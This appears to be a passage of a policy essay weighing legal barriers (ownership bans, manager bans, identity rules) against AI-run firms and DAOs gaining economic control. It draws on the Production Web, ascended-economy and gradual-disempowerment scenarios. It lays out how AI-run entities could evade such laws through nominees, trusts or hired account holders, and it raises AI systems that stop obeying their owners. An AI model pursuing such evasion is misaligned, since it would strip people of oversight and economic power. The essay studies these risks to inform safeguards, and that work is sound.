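| Production Web 1d | Ownership ban | DAOs buy shares and land | Nominees, or human-owned firms advised by DAOs | Months with nominees, years with real owners | DAOs, or whoever controls the human-owned firms |
| Production Web 1d | Manager ban | DAOs operate without people | A human who approves each DAO's deals | Years, if the review is real | The humans who approve, or DAOs if approval is a formality |
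| Production Web 1d | Identity rule | DAOs trade shares | A helper with a brokerage account | Weeks | DAOs |
| Production Web 1d | Ownership ban, one exception | DAOs hold property directly in strict countries | A company in the permissive country | Weeks | DAOs |
| Ascended economy | Ownership ban | Firms lose their last human owner | Owners who never take income | Indefinite, unless most owners stay passive | Human owners |
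| Ascended economy | Manager ban | Software-run funds buy firms | A fund manager who follows the software | Years, if the review is real | Human managers and owners |
| Ascended economy | Identity rule | Firms without people open accounts | A hired account holder | Little | Automated firms |
| Ascended economy | Ownership ban, one exception | Ownerless firms form in strict countries | Ownerless firms in the permissive country | As long as that country needs to build or buy the industries | Automated firms there |
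| Gradual disempowerment | Ownership ban | Income goes to AI systems | Income goes to shareholders | None for the loss of jobs | Large shareholders and governments |
| Gradual disempowerment | Manager ban | Firms hand decisions to AI | Managers who rely on AI advice | Years, if they think for themselves | Managers, shareholders and governments |
| Gradual disempowerment | Identity rule | None | Nothing needed | None | Increasingly, AI systems |
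| Gradual disempowerment | Ownership ban, one exception | Income goes to AI systems in strict countries | Firms move to the permissive country | Until other countries relax their laws | That country's firms and government |

Critch has in effect tested an identity rule on the Production Web story. The companies stop using banks in versions 1a and 1b but keep using them in version 1c, and people lose control in all three. Companies with human directors and shareholders can satisfy such a rule because they always have somebody to name on a bank's form.

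An ownership ban would change version 1d much more, because the DAOs would need nominees to hold their shares and land. They could easily find some among the many companies they deal with. But if the police caught most of the nominees, the DAOs would have to work through firms with real shareholders, who would keep the profits and could refuse a deal. A DAO would then be little more than a very good adviser, like the management software in version 1a. With the ban, the story would take longer than two years but might still end badly.

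People would at least have more warning. Other DAOs subsidize the one that gives away houses because they benefit from the good publicity, but human shareholders would probably refuse to fund it. Without gifts to keep them quiet, homeowners who were losing money would complain while governments could still act.

The ownership ban works best against the ascended economy, where steel and mining-robot companies sell only to each other, because that arrangement ends as soon as one human owner wants income. But Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that families can already set up trusts that prevent descendants from spending their inheritance quickly. A steel company owned by such a trust would have human beneficiaries on paper and could still reinvest nearly all its profits for generations.

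An identity rule has a different gap. In the Slate Star Codex post, Alexander imagines an automated version of Uber that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a bounty to anyone who supplies its computing power. He thinks a government would have to arrest every driver and passenger to destroy it. The app would never need a bank account, and the drivers, who would need one to buy gasoline, are real people who can open accounts in their own names.

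Only the manager ban could slow all four stories considerably, because it limits what AI systems do rather than what they own. If human approval slowed every firm in version 1a as much as waiting for people slows Claude at Anthropic, about fivefold, events that take five years would take 25. But approval slows firms only if managers take time to think. If they sign whatever the software recommends, firms and the story move almost as fast as before, so the ban offers little protection.

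### People keep every share

None of these barriers stops firms from replacing their workers. Even if the ownership ban works perfectly and every AI system does what its owner wants, the heiress still collects $10 million a year from the battery company. The company's former engineers get nothing from the automated economy unless they own shares.

According to Trammell and Patel, 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the country, and a cheap house is of little use for building robots or running computers. Small investors also can't buy into many of the fastest-growing firms because they are privately held. Such companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%.

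In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue, as *Gradual Disempowerment* does, that governments and companies invest in ordinary people mainly out of self-interest, so they may stop once AI does the work. The people who own the AI systems, land and power stations could then trade with one another. Drago and Laine named this the intelligence curse after the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals neglect their citizens.

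Drago and Laine's examples show how much outcomes can vary among resource-rich countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved over $300,000 per citizen. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared the two autocracies and found that credible threats of revolt push such rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, so they put more hope in strong democratic institutions and an economy that still needs people.

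An automated economy could easily afford to support everyone. Suppose a country produces $60,000 per person and pays 60% of it, or $36,000, in wages. Automation triples output to $180,000 per person, and all of it goes to shareholders. A 20% tax, shared equally, would give each person the same $36,000. The former engineers would become poor only if the government didn't collect the tax or if the prices of land and energy rose too far.

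Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that don't. The ending would be multipolar because many firms and governments would hold power, and competition among them would help produce a result few people want. Humanity would survive and some humans would still direct the economy, but it would be a catastrophe for people with no shares and no effective vote, who could permanently lose control of their future. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) uses the term "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome, for a similar case in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

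The owners might not stay safe either. If their AI systems stopped obeying them, there would be no human workers to strike or soldiers to refuse orders, so the few people still in power would have to solve the problem alone.

### Objections to the intelligence curse

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that workers' share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if capital keeps growing faster than labor forever. Rapid progress works against endless capital growth because it makes last year's machines obsolete, so investors need higher returns to keep buying new ones. Capital's share might level off at 60% or 70%. Workers would then keep some bargaining power, and heavy taxes on capital could hurt them by discouraging investment that raises wages. This is a good reason to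 doubt that workers' share will fall to zero, but the total paid to workers could stay large while many individuals lost their jobs for good.

When Drago and Laine presented *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one reader objected that AI able to run the whole economy could already create military or biological threats, making unemployment a minor worry. Drago and Laine agreed about the danger but answered that somebody should prepare for the case where humanity survives it. Another reader expected coups, propaganda or lobbying to do more damage than slow economic pressure. They replied that coups and lobbying become easier once the public has no economic role. They seem right, because a government that needs neither workers nor soldiers has less to fear from a general strike.

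Alexander is more hopeful in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to a Laine essay that later became part of the series. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments will intervene and that voters will tax immortal, unemployed billionaires more readily than they tax entrepreneurs today. A multipolar world could help, since rival AI companies might be unable to form a coalition strong enough to overthrow a government. His argument depends on elections still deciding who governs, and none of the four barriers directly protects elections.

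### What the barriers cost a country

Keeping an ownership ban should have a fairly small economic cost, because human-owned firms can use the same AI systems as ownerless ones. The ban slows growth mainly because human owners take money out of their firms, and most voters would probably accept that.

A ban on AI managers costs much more, because it gives up the speed of full automation. Reid and colleagues warn that market forces do little to prevent such automation, because the harm, such as people losing a say over their own lives, isn't economic. Suppose requiring human approval cuts a country's growth from 5% to 3% a year. After 20 years, its economy would be about a third smaller than that of a rival that started at the same size but had no ban. If automation raised growth to 30% without the approval requirement and 20% with it, the country's economy would end up a fifth the size of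 its rival's.

Investors would also leave faster. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal capital in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take a year at most. Today a small tax haven has few workers, so its real economy stays small, and larger countries can punish it with little harm to themselves. Robot factories would remove that limit. A permissive country might outgrow the rest of the world combined and be able to threaten anyone who tried to sanction it.

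LoPucki's work on jurisdictions suggests that a single exception can undermine a ban. But a permissive country would at first still need other countries' minerals, machines and customers, and those countries could refuse to let its ownerless firms buy land or open bank accounts. The early years are important because those countries would lose this advantage once the permissive country could make everything it needed.

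### Governments that depend on AI-run firms

AI-run firms may provide a growing share of the money that governments use to enforce these laws. Drago and Laine note that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's government revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that got three quarters of its revenue from AI-run firms would have to cut most of its budget if it shut them all down.

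*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose their reason to care about citizens. In support, it claims that most people in several oil states, including Oman, live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's fall in child mortality. The advice still seems sound, because legislators who depend on workers' votes and taxes have more reason to protect workers than their successors may have.

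But a tax could also strengthen the dependence. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, in which the best rate depends on how much people discount the future. A patient government might leave the systems most of their wealth so that it can collect more tax later, much as a fishing community leaves most of the fish to breed. Anyone who fears AI ownership would object that AI systems, unlike fish, could learn to resist.

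Firms could also weaken an ownership ban without breaking it. Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful AI-run company might rationally pay its AI systems "salaries", meaning permission to use some of the company's assets for their own goals. The company would still legally own those assets. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes detecting a gradual loss of human control by measuring what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision.

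### Medieval England and owners that never died

England once tried to limit how much land undying owners could hold. When a landholder died, his feudal lord could usually collect payments from the heir. A monastery never died, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost that income for good. In 1279 the Statute of Mortmain ("dead hand") banned religious bodies from acquiring more land.

Donors got around the ban on giving land to monasteries by giving it to trusted individuals who held it for a monastery's benefit, and Parliament didn't extend the ban to this arrangement until 1391. The Crown also earned income by selling exemptions from its own law. Monasteries remained major landowners until Henry VIII began closing them and taking their property in 1536.

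England's mortmain law, which restricted transfers of land to the Church, lasted for centuries but had two weaknesses that a ban on AI systems owning firms would probably share. Monasteries could easily evade it through people willing to lend their names, and the government profited from granting exceptions. The Crown could still seize the monasteries' land more than 250 years later because the monks couldn't defend it. The companies in the Production Web story have well-defended factories and supply people's basic needs, so a government might not be able to seize them after a similar delay.

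American foundations, which also have no owners, face a milder limit. They generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, though Trammell and Patel report that they can largely avoid this. Even if foundations complied, the rule would restrain them very little in an automated economy. A foundation that earned 20% a year and spent 5% would still double its wealth about every five years.

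### Which barrier is worth its cost?

People who think AI systems could cause a catastrophe just by running firms should prefer a ban on AI managers, but only for essentials such as food, electricity and weapons. A ban across the whole economy would be expensive and hard to maintain. A narrow ban would let people shut down the other firms without starving. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters could forbid AI operations in critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness. Governments would have to avoid rules that only a few giant companies could satisfy, since Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that centralizing AI is the most likely way to cause the curse.

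People who trust human ownership as a safeguard benefit most from a ban on AI ownership, which preserves that safeguard and does little harm to human-owned firms. They have less reason to support a ban on AI managers, because they expect owners to replace bad managers. Protecting people without shares would also require taxes or a way to give every citizen some capital.

For people who see AI ownership as the dangerous step, the ownership ban is also the most worthwhile barrier if nearly every country adopts it. If one important country refuses, an identity rule becomes more useful, because each government can impose it on its own banks and brokers without anyone else's consent. The rule would keep foreign ownerless firms out of local markets if banks had to trace owners as well as record a name.

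Supporters of legal standing for AI-run firms would probably choose the identity rule from the start. It gives victims a person to look for and lets the AI system keep running the company, while a broad manager ban would outlaw the firms they want to regulate. They could add a liability rule for software that nobody supervises. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* suggests that courts could hold an AI system's original owner strictly liable (without proof of carelessness), even after the system has formed a company of its own. Anyone thinking of setting an AI system free would then have to consider the harm its company might cause.
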